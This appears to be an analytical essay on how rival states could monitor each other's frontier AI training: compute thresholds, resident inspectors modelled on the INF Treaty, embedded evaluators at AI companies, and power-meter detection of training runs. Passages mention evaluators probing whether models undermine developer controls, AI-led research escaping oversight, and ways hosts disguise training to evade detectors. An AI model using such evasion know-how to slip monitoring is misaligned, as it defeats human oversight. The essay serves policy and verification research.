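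The chips in the earlier example each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, and the largest sites can power several hundred thousand of them. With 500,000 chips, a run of $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP would take 87 days, close to the illustrative 90, and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take less than six days. In practice, a company rarely gives a whole site to one job, and using that many chips efficiently is hard. But a government determined to finish quickly could, in principle, train a model comparable to most of the 2026 Claude models within a week, before a cautious monitor had finished its first round of questions. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so such sites will become more common.

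### What should count as dangerous?

The simplest answer is a limit on computing. The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a category that includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use $10^{26}$, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower this to $10^{25}$. The MIRI draft treaty of November 2025 sets much lower limits. The last two columns of the table give the time a site of each size would need to reach each threshold.

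| Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | 10,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | MIRI draft: the run needs approval and monitoring | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |
| $10^{24}$ | MIRI draft: the run is illegal | 2.9 days | 83 minutes |
| $10^{25}$ | EU AI Act: the provider has extra duties | 29 days | 14 hours |
| $10^{26}$ | SB 53 and RAISE: the developer has safety duties | 289 days | 5.8 days |

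A monitor who waits for a run's cumulative compute to cross a threshold loses the time shown in the table before the assessment starts. It would be better to estimate the run's total compute from the number of chips working on it, and to ask about it on the first day. Ordinary runs could set off too many alarms even at a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above that level by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

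Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They chose low limits because setting them too high could be disastrous. Their ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about $5 \times 10^{24}$, both of which anyone can download. Limits this low may be a reasonable safety margin in a treaty meant to halt AI progress, but in an early-warning system without a treaty, they would trigger alarms about models the rival already has.

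The draft also limits unmonitored sites to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, which together would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, enough to require approval, and about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level of a prohibited run.

Another option is to define danger by the type of run. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, could substantially help to develop a model that could, or could be modified to do either. A rule might therefore single out runs that teach a model to do AI research. But commercial developers already train general-purpose models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a monitor would have to judge a run's purpose from work that looks much like ordinary commercial training.

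Measured capability comes closest to what a rival fears, but testers can't fully measure it until a model has been trained, which may be too late. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on an earlier sign called *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent forecasting tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and the training program rewards good results. According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but a higher score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests (149 against 137). A limit on loss would therefore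 have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse while barely harming the finished product.

Direct tests also have problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Even with good access, evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Two hostile governments will probably disagree about such judgments too, since even a company and an evaluator it invited in can.

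A workable system might use the amount of computing to decide when to ask questions, and capability tests to decide how worried to be. That would keep $d$ short, but the hardest part of the assessment would still require access to the model.

### Arnold's four objections

In the AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025), written before most of this evidence existed, Arnold doubted that rivals could observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Arnold warned that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new model design. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. They concern spying as well as agreed monitoring, so some weigh less heavily against a system of declared sites.

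Arnold thinks computing power, chips and data centers are poor proxies for AI progress, and that Hendrycks and colleagues give them too much weight. New algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from data could matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model that cost much less to develop than American frontier models and surprised senior US officials in January 2025.

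Later evidence mostly supports this objection. METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and Lorica reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. A monitor who had only counted operations could have missed the speedup. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

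But Kaplan adds that computing may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it. Some better algorithms are also useful only with large computers. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves almost no computing in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP but makes a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP four times as efficient. The objection is therefore strong against a threshold for single runs and weaker against monitoring everything a large site does, though the second approach would require a host to reveal much more of its business.

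Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before rivals understood what had happened, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within "minutes, hours, or days". METR's assessment is the best evidence so far on how the pace of AI progress is changing. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

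Those figures are less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests also consist largely of well-specified tasks, so the results may reveal little about messier work. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

A doubling is far slower than a takeoff in hours, but it means that an improvement that used to take a year now takes about six months, so a rival has half as long to notice it and respond. Rivals may also be unable to see part of that improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone do not clearly show the acceleration, and that it becomes hard to deny only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In December Anthropic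 disclosed that its best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model.

Some proposals would give monitors more time by lengthening $T$, even if $D$ stayed the same. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only after several months, perhaps nine, have passed since it finished training. Amodei has floated a pause of some days for safety tests before a new internal model starts such work. A few days would be too short even for the quick assessment, but nine months would greatly increase the time available in the illustrative example, provided that the danger came from using the model for research and that monitors could check that it stayed idle.

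Arnold's third worry is that development will be spread over many organizations and places. At least a dozen American laboratories were already building frontier models in 2025, and an intelligence service would have to follow them all. Agreed monitoring of data centers reduces this problem because many developers share a much smaller number of very large sites. The hardware is also concentrated in two countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022, and China about 10 percent.

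The worry is more serious when a single run uses several sites. Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters of chips, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Suppose a developer divides a run of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP equally among three declared sites. Each site would account for only $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, half of California's threshold, so monitors who reported on each site separately would find none above the threshold. They would need to combine their records during the run.

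Finally, Arnold argues that observation can become espionage. The information that lets a state judge how close its rival is to superintelligence may also help it get there first. Consent removes some of the danger, since a resident inspector does not cause the kind of incident that a captured spy does, but the METR assessment suggests that monitoring would still risk helping a rival. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from the report, because it "could accelerate other AI developers", although METR itself does not build competing models. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. This suggests a partial solution, in which a rival might learn the conclusions without seeing the trade secrets behind them, though it would then have to act on conclusions it could not check.

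### What monitors of declared sites would miss

However good its instruments were, a monitor would miss some dangerous work, such as a training run on chips that a state had never declared. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 96,000 H100s, which could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about a month. This estimate is crude because smuggled chips probably cost more, and many may have ended up in ordinary commercial data centers. But a state could still have enough undeclared chips for a frontier run.

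A state that follows known methods may also need less computing for experiments than a pioneer does, which would make its project smaller and harder to notice. There is little evidence for this. Epoch AI compared research spending with the cost of final training runs at two Chinese companies, and the results fit this idea at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

A state might try to avoid large sites by spreading one run over many small ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this, which extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. The simulation led MIRI to propose changing its draft treaty to limit the memory of unmonitored sites (to 1,280 gigabytes) as well as their computing speed. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times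 as many sites. The run would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that a state could keep this secret.

That estimate assumes that the treaty is already in force, so that governments have tracked down most of the world's existing chips, researchers who report violations have legal protection, and the United States and China can demand inspections of suspicious places. An early-warning arrangement limited to declared sites would have none of this, so rival states could not count on the same odds. Even without a treaty, recruitment could expose a secret program. Barnett notes that few people in the world can advance the frontier of AI, and that others might notice if a government recruited them.

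Better algorithms make hidden training easier every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest estimate, 16 H100s could match the result of a $10^{24}$-FLOP run, which would take them five years today, in about 200 days if they started two years from now. At the highest, they could do it in a month if they started one year from now. The MIRI draft would restrict research on algorithms to prevent this, but states that had agreed only to warn each other would presumably let such research continue. They would then have to keep lowering both their alarm thresholds and the minimum size at which a site must be declared.

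AI research done by AI systems may be the hardest activity to catch. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but according to Barnett it can then run the model on a few. If the model is good enough at AI research, it could keep finding better algorithms through inference alone. This could happen on declared chips at a declared site, in a workload the host had truthfully described as inference. METR's finding suggests that AI already does a good deal of such research at Anthropic, although people still direct it and the company still trains new models on large clusters.

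To notice a dangerous change here, a monitor would need to know what the models were working on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing among different uses. Power meters can't measure these things, so the information would have to come from the host or from evaluators with access to its internal systems.

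Even with the numbers, it is unclear when to issue a warning. Unlike a training run, a gradual handover of research to AI has no clear beginning or end. Barnett finds no clear point of no return for any of the developments that could put AI beyond governments' control, and suspects that people may recognize such a point only after passing it. Nobody can assign a value to $T$ without knowing where that point lies, so a monitor could report how fast AI-led research was growing but not how much time was left.

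## What could resident inspectors report?

Resident inspectors are monitors who live near a site and work there every day. At a declared data center, they could report a delivery of new chips within hours, but they could spend a month beside a rack of servers without learning what it was computing. Two experiences suggest how useful resident inspectors might be. The United States and the Soviet Union kept inspectors at each other's missile plants from 1988, and outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

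### Counting chips and watching the gate

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if the host let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips at a data center and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay there. The later MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would go further and at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. It would reduce the number of inspections once engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms for the chips.

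Inspectors would not have to count every chip, because they could check a random sample with the formula that nuclear inspectors use for containers of plutonium. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. The monitor wants a 95 percent chance of noticing if 125 of the servers are missing or contain a different chip. The formula gives

$n = 12{,}500\left(1 - 0.05^{1/125}\right) \approx 296$

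At three minutes for each server, two inspectors could finish in a working day.

A resident team could also watch the entrances, where a large expansion would be hard to miss. If each rack holds 72 chips, as in one common Nvidia design, 50,000 new chips would fill about 700 racks, or 70 truckloads at ten racks per truck. Technicians would then have to install, connect and test the equipment, so a report of the first trucks would probably give weeks of notice before a training run could use the new chips. This would be the earliest warning inspectors could give, but also the vaguest, because every growing AI company buys chips.

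The table compares the main kinds of observation. The delays are rough guesses, since no rival states have tried this at a data center.

| What inspectors do | What they could warn of | Likely delay | What they could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch deliveries | New chips or network equipment | Hours | What the host will use the equipment for |
| Check a sample of servers | Missing, extra or swapped chips | Until the next count | Whether the chips are busy |
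| Walk the halls and watch cameras | Moved racks or new cables | Hours to a day | Changes that engineers make in software |
| Read electricity meters | A site working much harder than before | Minutes to hours | Which job is using the power |
| Talk to staff | An unannounced run or a change of declared use | Unpredictable | Whether people are telling the truth |

None of the rows includes the software. A site with fast connections between its chips can switch from a harmless training run to a dangerous one without any change to the cabling. The technicians in the hall may not know about the switch either, because the engineers who start the job can be in another city.

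Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by checking that a physical limit stays in place. Suppose the host has declared the 10,000 chips from the earlier examples for inference and divided them into groups of at most 128 with only slow links between groups, as Scher and Thiergart propose. To train a large model efficiently across the 79 groups, the host would have to install faster links, and an inspector could notice the work the same day. Scher and Thiergart think such a scheme would need only minor modifications to existing technology and no access to the host's code. Inspectors could confirm even more easily that a hall full of chips was switched off. But the host would have to accept limits on its own hardware, and early warning was attractive partly because it could work without them.

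### Asking the people who work there

Employees can know about violations that cameras don't record. Baker and colleagues treat employee interviews and whistleblower programs as separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts, and whistleblowers would report through a narrow, non-public channel. Both methods are simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

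The number of people matters a great deal. If $k$ people know about a secret run and each has an independent probability $q$ of reporting it in time, the chance of at least one report is

$P = 1 - (1 - q)^k$

If $q$ is 2 percent, the chance of a tip is 64 percent when 50 people know and 18 percent when 10 do. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and might threaten their families. A tip may also come only after the run has finished.

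Unlike a team that flies in, resident inspectors get to know who normally works the night shift, and may notice when a familiar engineer disappears for a month or when the guards close a corridor. Such changes give them a reason to ask questions, though they aren't proof of anything.

### Thirteen years at Votkinsk and Magna

The closest precedent between rivals comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted missile with a longer range. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so the United States wanted to know what was leaving the plant.

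The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant on the other's territory for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty banned. Both teams began work in July 1988, and their mandate ended on May 31, 2001.

The resident inspectors worked at the gate and had no right to roam the factory. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave through a single portal with one road and one rail line. The plant could have at most two other exits, and sensors monitored those. At the portal, the inspectors could measure vehicles and use agreed imaging equipment, and a few times a year they could have a missile canister opened for inspection. In their free time, they could travel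 up to 50 kilometers from the site with their escorts' permission.

The most serious dispute at Votkinsk was over how the Americans could operate CargoScan, a machine they had brought to X-ray missile canisters. In March 1990, the Soviets shipped missiles from the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The US government protested, the two governments agreed on procedures, and scanning went ahead. That dispute concerned a single machine that the treaty already allowed in principle. A data center agreement would involve many more instruments, so the parties should agree on how they will be operated before inspectors arrive.

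American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START, until December 2009, for a total of 21 years that spanned the collapse of the Soviet Union. So a rival state can tolerate foreign inspectors at the gate of a very sensitive plant for that long, at least when it gets the same right in return.

The precedent's limits are just as important. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Even if inspectors had still been at the gate in Votkinsk, they would have had little chance of seeing that missile, because a different company had developed it.

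Inspectors at Votkinsk watched for a large, dangerous object, a missile, leaving the plant. At a data center, the large objects come in, while the dangerous product, a finished model, can leave through a fiber-optic cable or on a drive in someone's pocket. Gate inspectors could therefore warn that a host was preparing for a bigger run, but they could not see the run begin or stop the model from leaving.

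Staffing could be a problem too. Keeping one post occupied day and night takes about five people, so a team of 30 can cover six posts. Putting a team of that size at each of the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks would require 2,580 people.

### Outsiders inside the AI companies

The evaluators who now work inside AI companies have nearly the opposite strengths. They can examine models and training records, but they don't monitor the trucks entering a site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Those tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

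In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and similar access to internal tools to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

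METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can demand redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

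The terms were looser for METR's November report on the pace of research. METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see what was missing.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is to search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to saved versions of the model and to monitoring records. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs, mainly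 for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's job is to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

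The Transluce pilot is shorter, running for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and can bring disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will get the full report, but the public version may not include any results on internal-only models.

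Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to reporters that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

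### Why a rival state would get less

These arrangements show that outsiders can look at what software a developer is running, which the inspectors in the table could not do. But a rival government might not be able to send people to do the same.

Anthropic's announcement gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it cannot share with the public, but an early-warning monitor needs those facts most. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would limit a monitor even more, because a rival has most to fear from a model it has never seen. A company can let METR read such material because METR doesn't build competing models and would hurt its own reputation by leaking it, whereas a Chinese inspector in California or an American one in Inner Mongolia would work for the competitor.

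The attestation rule would also make a warning system too slow to be useful. If an engineer told a resident inspector over lunch that an unannounced run had started the night before, Apollo's terms would let the inspector report it only after the host confirmed it or the inspector found independent evidence. The rule protects a company from rumors, and the delay may be tolerable for a report due in four months. But a rival waiting for news of a three-day run would hear nothing until the run was over.

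Company evaluators can also take their time. METR's November report appeared a week after the team finished its work, which is fast for research but too slow for a warning. A government that receives a surprising report will want to check it, but no state would give its rival a model's weights. Reproducing a test may require them, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes.

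A more realistic design would have the rival's own inspectors watch the gate, the racks and the cables, while evaluators accepted by both sides examined the models and reported only a few agreed facts, such as whether a large run had begun. Nobody has tried this combination. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, but accepting support from one's own government is a much smaller step than letting a rival government in.

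### Capture, spying and expulsion

Inspectors who spend months among the people they watch may start to share their views, a problem that scholars of regulation call *capture*. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has.

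There is some evidence that METR thinks independently of Anthropic. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. However, this evidence does not address Gyges's point about authority.

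Inspectors from a rival state would probably report too much. Missing a training run would hurt their careers far more than raising a false alarm, so they might describe even routine deliveries of spare parts as a military buildup. Rotating staff would help keep inspectors from growing too friendly with their hosts, but it wouldn't solve this problem. It would be better to agree in advance on what inspectors must report, so that a routine delivery leads to a routine notice and inspectors don't have to decide whether to raise an alarm.

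The suspicion of spying is harder to remove, because it is partly justified. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposed treaty. To manage this risk, the INF Treaty let each side reject the other's proposed inspectors, escort those it admitted, and limit them to agreed equipment. OpenAI similarly screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. Under the wider approach, which arms controllers call *managed access*, the host may shield secrets irrelevant to the inspectors' question. At a data center, the host could cover screens and keep inspectors out of the offices while still letting them follow the cables. But a host can abuse each of these protections, for example by rejecting every inspector who understands AI networks.

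The host can also send the inspectors home. Iran showed how quickly a monitoring system can lose its inspectors when fighting starts, and a government that expects an attack on its data centers has reason to remove foreigners who know the layout. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a refusal to cooperate to indicate a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An expulsion would then serve as a very fast warning. In a crisis, though, the host might be hiding a training run or might only be afraid, and the rival would have no one inside to help it tell which. An agreement could make this a little easier to judge by requiring notice before a withdrawal and keeping the cameras on after the inspectors leave.

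## What can power and cooling measurements show?

A fast power meter can probably show within a day that a site is training a model when its host has declared only inference. It shows much less about the size of the run and nothing about what the finished model could do. Cooling equipment and satellite images mainly show how much computing a site could support. Researchers have tested detectors on recordings from single chips and on simulated data for whole sites, because companies don't share detailed power records from their data centers.

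### Why training has a rhythm

When many chips train a model together, each processes its own share of the data, then they exchange results before the next step. They draw a lot of power while they compute and usually less while they wait for the exchange to finish. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes thousands of chips raising and lowering their demand at the same time, so the cycle appears in the whole site's power use. The cycle repeats about once a second.

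Estimates of the swing in power draw vary. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a smoother power supply for AI racks, gives the example of a site that draws 35 megawatts while its chips compute and 7 while they communicate. In the model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), power drops by only about 30 percent, and the chips compute for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. The exact shape of the swing matters less for detection than the fact that it repeats.

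Power use is less regular during inference. Users send requests at unpredictable times, and the software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step. Power use can therefore fluctuate a lot, but normally not at regular intervals.

Some evidence suggests that instruments outside a working site can detect such rhythms. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of how data centers behave on the grid, describes a year-long record from Dominion, an electricity company in Virginia, in which demand rose and fell about 0.4 times a second. Engineers first mistook this for a stability problem in the grid and later recognized it as the computers' work cycle. However, a utility's record doesn't show which job caused the cycle, and finding a rhythm in hindsight is easier than raising a reliable alarm.

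### Where a meter can sit

A monitor could put a meter anywhere between a chip's power cable and the grid. A meter closer to the grid covers more chips but gives less detail about each.

| Position of the meter | What it records | What is missing or mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's power cable | Separate steps within a job, down to fractions of a millisecond | The work of all other chips |
| A rack | The combined rhythm of the chips in the rack | The fine detail of each chip |
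| The site's main supply | The rhythm of the largest job | Which chips are running it, and what smaller jobs are doing |
| The grid outside | Large swings in the site's demand | Most detail from inside, with other customers' use mixed in |

Power supplies remove some of the detail from a site's power measurements. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, a chip can change its power use within microseconds, but its power supply slows the change, so the site's demand takes about 50 milliseconds to follow. A pattern that repeats every second is slow enough to remain clearly visible in the site's demand.

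The meter also has to be fast. If it reports the average over an interval of $\tau$ seconds, a cycle that repeats $f$ times a second shrinks to the fraction

$A = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$

of its true size. With one cycle a second, a half-second average keeps 64 percent of the swing, and a one-second average removes it completely. Most commercial electricity meters in the United States record use every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Their data would show how much electricity a site used, but not the rhythm. Sensors that grid operators use to study disturbances commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, which is fast enough.

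Parshall, who mainly studies how to find undeclared computing, argues that the difference between training and inference can remain visible even beyond the site's meter. The total load is a much weaker clue. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a utility would notice a steady 10-megawatt load but could not tell from its size that it was AI. They add that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which a rival government can't count on without an agreement.

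A grid-side meter could still help when one run uses several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that if a developer spreads a closely synchronized job across several campuses, the power use of each campus shows the same cycle. In the earlier example of a run divided among three declared sites, each below the reporting threshold, matching cycles could give the monitors reason to count the sites together.

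Grid companies also want to smooth out the rhythm, because large, fast swings in power can damage equipment or cause blackouts. Southern Company, an American utility, limits swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. EasyRider would put batteries and filters in each rack, so that a sudden 80 percent drop in the rack's power would reach the grid as a gradual change over 30 seconds or more. If such equipment becomes common, a meter outside the site may record almost no rhythm even when the host isn't hiding anything. Monitors would then need a meter on the chips' side of the batteries. An agreement should settle the meter's location before the site is finished, since moving it inside the racks later would be much more intrusive.

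Backup power creates another gap, because a site that switches to its own generators can look the same at the grid connection as one that has stopped computing. On July 22, 2026, a single fault on a power line caused data centers with a combined demand of about 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup supplies. Monitors would have to meter the backup supplies as well to tell whether a site was still computing after such a switch.

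### Recordings from a single chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) provides the most detailed laboratory evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, an Nvidia AI chip, and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million samples a second. The traces covered training and inference with 17 openly available models, and 25 activities unrelated to AI, including idling. When tested on models it had not encountered before, a program sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

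A chip working alone doesn't wait for other chips, so the program had to use other features. The most recognizable was the update to the model's weights at the end of each training step, which doesn't happen in inference. During the update, the chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and its power use dips briefly.

Operators can try to disguise training as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of disguised training to test their program. When it had learned only from ordinary traces, its detection rates ranged from about 30 to 100 percent. Learning from other kinds of disguise raised the range to 48–100 percent, and an extra rule for spotting the weight update raised it to 98–100 percent. Those last figures are encouraging, but the researchers designed both the disguises and the rule, and a government with months to prepare might hide training better.

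The inspectors own the probe, so they can trust it more than the chip's own power readings, which the host's software could falsify. But someone has to attach it, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably need people on site continuously.

Attaching a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a large project, but inspectors might need to probe only a random sample. If a run used a tenth of the chips, there would be a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of 50 randomly placed probes was on a chip in the run ($1 - 0.9^{50}$). Sampling works only if the host cannot predict where the probes will be and if results from a single H200 also hold for other chips. Nobody has yet shown that they do with this method.

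### Simulated power data for whole sites

A single meter on the main supply would be much simpler to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one would be enough to detect a large training run. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. In half of their cases, a large training run used 90 percent of the peak power for AI computing, and several small training jobs shared the rest. In the other half, inference replaced the large run.

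A real training rhythm drifts, because a hot chip or a congested network slows every step. A test that looks for one fixed frequency can therefore lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a changing frequency. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

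$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right]$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency band chosen in frame $j$, and $L_{k_j,j}$ is the strength of that band relative to the other bands, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum subtracts a penalty for every jump between bands. A strong rhythm that drifts slowly scores well. Inference scores poorly because its strongest frequency keeps jumping.

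When the simulated operator hid nothing, this method detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. With a moderate drift, it detected all of them, while the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 23 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent.

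A 1 percent false-alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to each five-minute window, and a day has 288 of them. A monitor that reacted to every flagged window would have about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried combining the evidence from many windows, with a target of one false alarm in 1,000 monitored runs. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms. If monitors restarted it every day at each of the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks, the target rate would give about one false alarm every 12 days. (How many false alarms two rivals could tolerate depends on what they do when one arrives.)

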